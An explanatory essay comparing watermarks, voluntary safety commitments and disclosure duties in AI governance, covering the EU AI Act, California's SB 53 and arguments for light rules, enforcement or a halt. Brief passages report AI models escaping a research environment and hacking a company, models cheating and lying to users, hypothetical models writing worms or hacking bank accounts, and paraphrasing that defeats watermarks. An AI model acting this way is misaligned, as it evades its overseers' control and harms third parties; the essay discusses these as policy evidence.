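# Watermarks, voluntary commitments and disclosure forms in AI governance: what they achieve and what they miss

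## The three instruments and what each asks of a company

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments dealing with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) have relied heavily on three soft instruments. They have asked companies to mark what their models produce (watermarks), to make public promises about safety (voluntary commitments), and to publish or file information about the models (disclosure forms). None of the three gives an authority the power to stop anyone from building or using a system.

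A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually imperceptible to people, that a detector with the right key can find. The US company Anthropic, for example, watermarks text from its Claude language models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the model uses a secret key to choose between words that would work about equally well, and anyone with the key can later estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a passage. The watermark adds no hidden characters and contains nothing that identifies the user.

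Watermarking is meant to counter deception. In an explanatory paragraph of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lawmakers worry that synthetic content is increasingly hard to tell from human content, and they list misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as the results (*Recital 133*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) adds more modest motives, such as protecting school essays and job applications, or keeping AI output out of the data on which developers train their next models.

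A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The best-known set dates from 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. The concern was that companies would release unsafe systems. The fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The first is to test systems for security before release, partly with independent experts, against risks that include biosecurity and cybersecurity. This promise does not set a minimum amount of testing or require a company to hold back a model that tests badly.

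The same fact sheet also contains promises to develop watermarking and to report publicly on what each system can and cannot do. So the White House was already using voluntary commitments to obtain watermarks and disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes the watermarking promise as covering audio and visual content, which leaves out text.

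A disclosure form is a set list of facts that a developer must publish or file. Two common types are the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model to report its test results, and the incident report. The European Commission has written a template that providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) use to summarise the content they used for training. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions this template together with the documentation that these providers must supply to regulators and to companies building on their models.

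Disclosure is meant to give regulators and customers information that a developer has and they mostly lack, such as what went into a model and how it did in tests. Convergence Analysis, a research group, compares such duties with nutrition labels on food, lists of side effects for medicines and safety instructions for machinery. The medicine comparison flatters AI disclosure, because a drug needs a regulator's approval as well as a leaflet before it can be sold. It also matters which facts a form requests. A reader will learn rather little from a summary of training content about whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. Reports on capabilities and test results bear on that question much more directly.

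### Watermark, metadata and label

Policy texts often fail to distinguish between kinds of marking. NIST, the US standards institute, described one of its tasks under a 2023 executive order as "detecting and labeling synthetic content, with techniques such as watermarking". But a reader without a detector can't see an imperceptible watermark, so it doesn't work as a label for them. Specialists also disagree on the terms. OpenAI's early DALL-E images had five coloured squares in a bottom corner, which Srinivasan counts as a simple watermark and Convergence Analysis calls a label. Anthropic uses "metadata label" for something that is neither a watermark nor a label, and warns readers that it is "very different from a watermark".

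Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In C2PA's glossary, the record is a "manifest" of digitally signed assertions about a file's origin, and "Content Credential" is the everyday name for it. A label, by contrast, is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content.

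Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a photorealistic image of a flood in a real city. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company attaches a Content Credential to the image file and embeds SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, in the pixels. If a second person takes a screenshot, the credential is lost because the screenshot is a new file. The watermark may well survive, but it holds much less information than the credential. Viewers can't see either one in the original or the screenshot, so the image also needs a visible label.

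EU law sets separate duties for machine-readable signals and visible notices. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the signal "marking", whether it is metadata or a watermark, and the visible notice "disclosure" or "labeling". The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, is responsible for marking synthetic audio, images, video and text. The European Commission says this duty does not cover source code or output that passes only between machines.

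The deployer, meaning the organisation or professional that uses the system, must label deepfakes. These are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer must also label AI text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance or an editor has taken control of it. An advertising agency that ran the flood picture as though it were real would have to add a label, even though the picture already carries OpenAI's hidden marks. A private person who posted the same picture for fun would not have to label it, because the Act does not cover personal use.

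### From a promise to a power to block

These arrangements range from voluntary to binding, and some of the more important ones fall in between.

The loosest arrangements are pure promises, such as the White House commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations accepted around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the text of the latter. Each organisation agrees to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, each promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

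That is a severe restraint on paper, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They may change their approach as long as they explain why, and the text contains no penalty for a company that goes ahead anyway. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

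A voluntary code is stricter when it is tied to a legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is optional, but the companies it is meant for must comply with Article 50 of the AI Act whether or not they sign. According to IPTC (2026), the code pairs signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. A company that signs can rely on the code's measures to show that it complies, while one that doesn't has to show that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission notes that different national authorities will judge those methods individually. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026.

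The next instrument is the legal duty to disclose, and Article 50 of the AI Act is an example. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty has already changed what companies do with text, which the 2023 promise left out. Anthropic says it watermarks Claude's text to comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI extended its own marking to text in the EU in October 2026 for the same reason. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

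Providers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties, and the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand those documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, can also evaluate a model, if necessary with independent experts and access to source code. The regulator therefore no longer has to rely on the company's account, although an evaluation alone does not stop the company from doing anything.

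The power to block a model is at the far end of the scale. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. These requests have force because the Act elsewhere lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. Under Article 93, if a provider in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can also turn that voluntary offer into a binding commitment by decision.

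The instruments also differ in what they require a company to do to its system. A provider that marks every image and every paragraph has fully met the marking duty, which carries a fine for missing marks but doesn't limit how powerful a model the provider trains or how it uses the model. Similarly, a provider that truthfully records that its model is good at breaking into networks has met the documentation duty, and whether it must also do something about the model depends on other parts of the law. Duties like these are legally binding but require little change to the system. A company that kept the Seoul promise, by contrast, could end up abandoning a model, but no law requires the company to keep it.

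Good disclosure documents still help a regulator decide which models to evaluate. That matters because the Commission can demand risk-reducing measures under Article 93 only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

### What counts as a capable system

How much the softness of these instruments matters depends on the system. For a tool that drafts product descriptions, a watermark and some documentation may be enough. A capable system, meaning one whose abilities could cause severe harm, is a harder test.

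Governments and companies have mostly had a few kinds of harm in mind. One is help with weapons. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government gave building biological and chemical weapons as its example. Another is cyberattack, where a model finds weaknesses in software and writes the code to exploit them. A third is autonomous action, where an AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks and can delete data, move money or enter other people's systems without a person approving each step. None of these harms requires deception. For example, a working exploit does the same damage whether or not its victim knows that an AI wrote it.

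Two official terms are close to "capable system" but don't mean the same thing. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can leave the category when better models appear, though it is no less dangerous. The copy of the AI Act in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "systemic risk" as arising from a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities, but the risk can depend on the model's market reach as well as on harm to health, safety or security.

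A capable system is also not always a product. Its developer may use it in-house before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Or the developer may make the model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

### Timeline

- 21 July 2023: The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven AI companies.
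- November 2023: At the UK's AI Safety Summit, seven companies announce policies on identifying AI-generated material, as Srinivasan records.
- 29 April 2024: NIST releases a draft publication on reducing the risks of synthetic content.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen organisations agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force, a date given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).
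- 7 February 2025: More organisations appear on the Seoul list in an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 10 June 2026: The EU's final marking and labelling code appears, with the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).
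- 29 June 2026: The Council of the EU adopts the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that, as Ropes & Gray explain, gives systems already on the market until December to add marks.
- 20 July 2026: Guidance on who must mark and label follows, with the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).
- 2 August 2026: Article 50 begins to apply, and the Commission's enforcement powers start.
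- 2 December 2026: The grace period ends, and the marking duty now covers older generative systems too.

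## The case for promises, marks and disclosure

People defend promises, marks and disclosure for two different reasons. Some expect these measures to turn into binding law once companies have found out which practices work. Others think light measures are enough and that heavier ones would do harm. The two groups can back the same company pledge today and still disagree about what should come after it.

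### A stage on the way to law

*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, describes the first view as a cycle. He wrote the essay at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others were publishing safety frameworks. In his account, one company first adopts an internal policy. Governments then gather several companies around broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. As the companies work out how to meet those goals, workable practices become industry best practice. If too few companies follow them, or they prove too weak, legislators write them into law and may add requirements that nobody volunteered for. His precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations and the US regulator later based its rules on them.

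Wildeford argues for trying voluntary commitments before legislation because legislators find it hard to regulate dangers that nobody has studied well. He points to the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. If companies try a practice voluntarily first, legislators can see whether it works before they require it of everyone.

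He also thinks existing law covers more than critics suppose. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the US communications regulator relied on a 1991 robocall law. The consultant faced a $6 million fine.

In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, Andrew Ng (2023) argued that the White House watermarking pledge also reduced the commercial pressure not to watermark, because the government pushed all the leading providers to make the same promise. A business that uses AI to write marketing copy may not want readers to know, so a provider that marks its output could lose customers to one that doesn't. Ng found most of the White House promises too vague to measure, but he thought watermarking was concrete enough to test the whole voluntary approach. He suggested checking after three or six months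 which companies had built a robust system, a weak one or none.

Wildeford acknowledges where his argument may fail. Companies can withdraw a promise at any time, and the damage to their reputation depends on governments and the public paying attention. Aviation had decades to complete the cycle, while AI systems can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Regulators of older technologies also learned from disasters, as when Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a collapse killed 78 people in 1911. An AI failure could be too large to learn from. Wildeford therefore calls the Paris commitments "a beginning rather than an end". His doubts seem to me to apply mostly to capable systems, where a slow cycle would do the most harm.

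### How industry practice can bind a company in court

Courts might hold companies to a common practice before any legislature does. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain how this could work under US tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and a developer that neglects this duty may have to pay if its system does damage. Courts decide what reasonable care required by looking at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. They generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence".

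Suppose most leading developers test each new model for its ability to attack computer networks, but one developer skips the test. If a criminal then uses that developer's model to build a computer worm, the victims' lawyers can point to the other companies' testing. The skipped test could count against the developer even if it had never signed a commitment. But a promise alone would probably not have this effect. According to Wildeford, companies must actually follow the practice, experts must generally approve of it, and it must be common, if not universal.

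Negligence law could also cover systems that a watermark can't. In one of the three cases that van der Merwe and colleagues imagine, researchers testing an unreleased model prompt it to write a worm, which escapes and damages machines around the world. In another, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The first case looks less hypothetical than it did in 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

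Van der Merwe and colleagues would still choose regulation over tort law if forced to pick one. A victim has to trace the injury to a particular developer, and someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Most claims settle before judgment, which slows the growth of precedent. Courts may disagree about whether a developer is responsible for a criminal's misuse of its model, as they already do about gun manufacturers. Weil (2024) rejects this supporting role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* and argues that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI".

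This argument is in tension with the case for disclosure, because a developer that investigates a danger and writes it down may be creating evidence for people who later sue it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan still defended negligence as the main basis for AI liability. But he warned that fear of lawsuits would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he concluded that regulation in advance of harm was "urgently required". In 2024, he and his co-authors had suggested one remedy, a law requiring companies to investigate and document the risks so that ignorance would no longer protect them.

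### Transparency first

Another reason for such a disclosure duty, according to supporters of transparency-first policy, is that a government has to see what developers are doing before it can regulate them well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill.

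Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons why governments in particular need the information. Agencies that buy AI have to know what they are buying. Lawmakers who understand developers' safety practices can judge whether another rule is needed. Enforcers with limited resources can use the information to focus on the conduct that worries them most.

Bommasani and colleagues use the oil industry's history to warn that officials can miss the time to act when an industry controls the evidence. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company's public statements presented such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies have the same motives.

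They expect disclosure to cost little, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also expect published and verified safety measures to start a "race to the top", since outsiders would notice a company that fell behind. But they describe transparency as "often insufficient" for accountability. Their "trust but verify" approach adds independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

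Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and a system card, and that lying about compliance with the framework be illegal. The company suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. It argued against detailed government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It said disclosure could give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further, and a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing what they now publish by choice. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill, it warned that without such a requirement, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

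Anthropic has an interest here, since its proposal closely resembled what it was already doing. But in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient". The framework keeps the disclosure duties and adds a risk report every six months, which would also cover substantially riskier models that a developer uses only internally. It calls for independent evaluators and for some way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Anthropic thus went from proposing disclosure to proposing much stronger powers in under a year. The stepping-stone argument predicts this sequence, although a company can change its proposals much more easily than a legislature can change the law.

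In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a related strategy of avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act. They argue that some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

The first view as a whole depends on several factual claims:

- Enough companies keep their promises for long enough to create a common practice.
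- Legislators then adopt that practice, and don't take the promises as a reason to leave the matter alone.
- This happens before a capable system causes harm that nobody can undo.
- Disclosures contain the facts that officials need, and officials act on them.
- For the negligence argument, victims can trace their injuries to a developer that is able to pay.

### Light measures as the destination

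People who hold the second view don't need soft instruments to lead to anything further. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed case on content. It objects to rules that single out AI. Someone who wants to deceive can remove a watermark or use an open-weight model that doesn't add one. If the law leads people to expect marks on AI content, they may mistake an unmarked fake for human work. A mark also doesn't show whether content is accurate, so readers might distrust a careful AI-written report and believe a misleading article by a person.

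Lisinska and Castro would instead encourage voluntary C2PA metadata on all digital content, whether a person or an AI made it. Government agencies would adopt the standard first, and public campaigns would teach people how to use it. They argue that people may believe a harmful fake if someone removes its warning label, whereas removing the provenance record from a genuine photograph does little harm. They would therefore rather help honest publishers prove where their work came from than rely on dishonest ones to leave a warning in place.

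They want specific rules for particular harms. Political campaigns would have to disclose materially deceptive media that they knowingly distribute, even if no AI was involved. Revenge-porn laws would cover faked sexual images, and courts would enforce existing copyright law against AI imitations as they do against human ones. The new laws in this programme would regulate what people do with content, not the building of models.

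The argument also extends to the models themselves. In testimony to Congress, Thierer contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with an American "try-first" one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that policy should presume people are free to use a general-purpose technology and respond narrowly to specific concerns, as the US did with the early internet. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praises the Trump administration's legislative framework for relying on existing legal doctrines and concentrating on "harms rather than speculative risks". It also warns that fifty state regimes would raise compliance costs for businesses. After the midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argued that the prospect of a presidential veto gave Congress an opening to pass light-touch rules that address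 core concerns.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and current adviser, makes the sharpest charge against heavier regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means a large company using fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily meet and its smaller rivals can't. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

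By August 2026 Sacks had extended the argument to any new AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in America. According to Kahn, he predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that America would be handicapped against China, which would not accept the same limits. He also regards frontier AI as "too powerful to centralize", so in his view rules that leave it with a few companies would themselves be dangerous. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese open-weight model outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one public leaderboard at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks responded that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet".

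Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries to design rules that slow the frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a revenue or spending threshold. Kahn agrees with Amodei on this point, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier. He adds that China's rules on labelling AI content are already stricter than those in the US.

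The two men may disagree less than they appear to. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, but he allowed that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". His complaint, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), was about the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will cross a fixed threshold. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that cross the same threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A law with both conditions would cover few startups, so Sacks's objection would be much stronger against one that used only the compute threshold.

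For content, the light-touch view holds only if honest publishers adopt provenance metadata without a mandate, the records survive ordinary sharing, and viewers check and understand them. For models, it holds only if the costs of stricter rules fall mainly on smaller firms even after exemptions, those rules slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on, and developers have enough reason of their own to make capable systems safe. Sacks put that responsibility on developers in a September 2026 interview, covered in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic". The hardest claim to establish is that governments can wait for a specific harm and then respond. That is plausible for a faked photograph, which a court can deal with afterwards, but for a biological weapon or a large cyberattack it holds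 only if such harms are very unlikely or existing safeguards would prevent them.

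## The case that these instruments are too weak or aimed at the wrong thing

Critics call watermarks, voluntary commitments and disclosure forms inadequate for two different reasons. Some think these are sensible tools that achieve little because nobody sets standards for them, checks them or punishes failures, and they want governments to add that enforcement. Others think enforcement would do little to reduce the worst risks, because those come from what a system can do. A watermark that passed every audit, for example, wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model. These critics want governments to control which systems companies build.

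### Symbolic compliance

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) make the fullest case for enforcement in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. They worry about "symbolic compliance", in which a company announces a watermark, the public and regulators take this as a sign of safety, and no outsider can tell whether the watermark works. They blame three assumptions they find in laws and policy documents.

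California's SB 942 requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and the EU's AI Act requires marking methods to be "effective and robust", both only as far as is technically feasible. Neither law specifies how much editing a mark must survive, so a company can install a weak watermark and still claim to comply. In a trial by Nemecek and colleagues, paraphrasing or summarising the text defeated the detector every time, though the trial used only five prompts and one open Google model.

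Policymakers also assume that outsiders can check for a mark. To detect Google's SynthID watermark in text, a person needs the configuration the model used to generate it. Outsiders have to apply to Google for the main configurations in use, so a regulator would depend on Google for what it needs to check the company.

The last assumption is that companies will choose to mark their output well. Fifteen companies had joined the White House commitments by September 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the executive order that had built on those commitments, which left the official status of watermarking in the US unclear.

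Nemecek and colleagues then explain why a company has little reason to do better. It can earn goodwill with little effort by announcing a watermark, whether or not the mark works well. A strong mark that others can check is harder to provide. If the company publishes its detector, attackers can edit a text until the mark disappears, or forge the mark on something a person wrote. If it keeps the detector private, it has to manage keys and decide who gets access. A company that marks its output when its rivals don't may lose users to them, and a change of government may make the investment pointless.

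Ng also saw that fear of losing users discouraged companies from watermarking, and he thought a joint pledge would solve the problem. Such a pledge probably does get every company to announce a watermark, but as long as nobody measures the watermarks, each company can still save effort by making its own weak.

The proposed remedy has three layers, and each depends on the one before:

- **Technical standards.** A shared library would hold standard edits, such as paraphrasing and translation for text, cropping and compression for images, and added noise for audio. Companies would run their watermarks through these tests, and the results would go into a public registry. In the draft scorecard, a text watermark gets top marks for paraphrasing if it survives at least 90% of paraphrasing tools, and a detector gets top marks if its false positive rate is below 0.1%.
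- **Audits.** Independent auditors would test each system before release, at intervals afterwards, and again after any failure. They would submit content and see the detector's verdict without seeing the key. Access would need limits, because someone who can query a detector again and again can work out how to evade it.
- **Enforcement.** Systems without a certificate could not operate in settings such as elections and education. Companies that refused an audit or failed one could face fines or a place on a public list.

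The EU has since introduced fines. But for companies outside its code of practice, each national authority will judge for itself whether a marking method is good enough. Without a common test, that is close to the situation Nemecek and colleagues warned about. They accept that their scheme would burden small firms and that modified open-source models could bypass it. They say less about another limit, which is that a standard can expose weak watermarks without making strong ones possible. If no watermark survives a good paraphrase, testing will mainly produce a registry of failures.

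Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) are more doubtful about the tools themselves. In their Mozilla report, *In Transparency We Trust?*, they rated how well each kind of disclosure could reduce the harms of undisclosed AI content. Visible and audible notices got "low", because they depend on people noticing, understanding and caring, and because someone who means to deceive won't add one. Machine-readable marks got "fair", because they are harder to remove but of little use without reliable detectors, which are often missing. The report calls this exercise "purely subjective", so the ratings are only informed opinion. Still, they suggest that enforcement would help machine-readable marks more than notices, because an auditor can test a detector but can't make people pay attention.

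Critics also complain that companies' promises lack enforcement. In 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* described company safety frameworks as "voluntary and unenforceable" and warned that pressure for profit can weaken good intentions. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute also evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis.

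California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the obvious test case for disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, and makes them legally accountable for keeping their own commitments. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) calls the law a first step but objects that it "lacks verification", and quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) contrasts the law with the inspections and verification that developed around nuclear power.

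Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) lists gaps in the act, including the lack of independent audits, a dedicated regulator and any prohibition on deploying a model. Adding audits and a regulator would not fill the third gap. An auditor could confirm that a company had honestly assessed its model as dangerous, and if no one had the power to block deployment, the company could still release it the next day.

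### The wrong target

The second group of critics starts from that possibility. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out its most developed version. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI escaping human control. By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

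1. Leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may get there quickly if AI takes over AI research.
2. Developers can't choose a model's goals directly. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can say with certainty how the resulting model will act in situations unlike its training.
3. Developers haven't solved easier problems of the same kind. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.
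4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could disempower humanity permanently, so nobody would get a second attempt. Even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.
5. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities, so governments have to set limits before training begins.
6. One cautious country can't do this alone. If the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

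A watermark has no bearing on any of these steps, because it matters only once a model has produced content for someone to read or look at. Disclosure has slightly more bearing, since Scher and colleagues' evidence for the third step includes a system card that Anthropic published for one of its own models. Outsiders learned about bad behaviour from the card, as intended, but the example doesn't help defenders of disclosure, because Anthropic went on building more capable models.

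This argument applies less easily to promises, since a company that kept the Seoul commitment might have to abandon a model. But the company chooses its own thresholds, it has to recognise when a model is about to cross one, and its rivals can carry on. If the fifth and sixth steps are right, a sincere promise could fail even if nobody broke it.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose a halt, possibly for decades, under an agreement led by the US and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would rule out new runs as large as some that companies had already completed by 2025.

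To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, at first with inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues rejected voluntary monitoring because some owners would refuse, and because the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

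The agreement would also restrict research, which its designers admit is "normally a bad idea". Without that restriction, better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on computation ineffective. They have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years, and a run at the 10²² threshold could then reach the level of ability that takes 10²⁴ today.

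The strength of this argument depends largely on its second, third and fourth steps, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view that developers will fail to solve the problem in time. They rely partly on expert opinion, such as a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller has good reason to reject a halt lasting decades. The narrower claim, that watermarks and disclosure forms don't limit what a model can do, holds even if the chance of extinction is tiny.

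Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will doesn't exist. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries and work up to the full agreement. That resembles Wildeford's cycle, except that they have decided in advance what the process should lead to.

### Ban, licence or slow down

People who agree that transparency doesn't constrain anyone disagree about what would. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an international ban. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, write that policies "that do not directly target ASI [artificial superintelligence] will predictably fail". They were criticising a proposed US ban on new data centres, which companies could get around by improving their algorithms or building abroad. A labelling rule is even less direct, so their objection applies to it too. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026),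 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, applies the same reasoning to export controls and pre-release testing, which he says "fall far short".

Bengio favours licensing. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, he called for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. The check before training would cover models that a company never releases. He also called for compulsory liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He said companies could slow down voluntarily, but "we shouldn't count on it". Two weeks later, in an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) also doubted that sufficient regulation would arrive in time.

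Amodei has moved towards this position without accepting a halt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic favoured transparency at first because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough for the binding rules in Anthropic's framework. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that careful developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. MIRI's answer to the last point is to bring China into the agreement, which depends heavily on whether each country could verify what the other was doing.

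The evidence most awkward for a transparency-first policy comes from legislators who wrote transparency laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois acts called coordinated efforts to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. Because AI was moving faster than government, they asked the companies for another voluntary commitment, a pacing framework to be negotiated at once, with outside verification and alongside further laws.

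### Harms that exist already

A treaty on superintelligence would do nothing about the damage that ordinary image and voice generators cause now. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe a September 2023 case in Spain in which over 20 girls, the youngest aged eleven, received AI-generated sexual pictures of themselves. They also discuss personalised phishing emails and a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering to Russia. MIRI's agreement would deliberately keep existing AI applications available, so abuses like these could continue under it. Defenders of marking rules can fairly reply that a rule against deception should be judged by whether it reduces deception.

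I think that reply is right, but a watermark isn't always the right remedy. If one of the Spanish images had been labeled, viewers would have known it was fake, but the girl would have been just as humiliated. Lisinska and Castro's proposal to extend revenge-porn laws to faked images addresses that harm better. Labels and watermarks help more when the harm depends on people believing the content, as with the Zelensky video.

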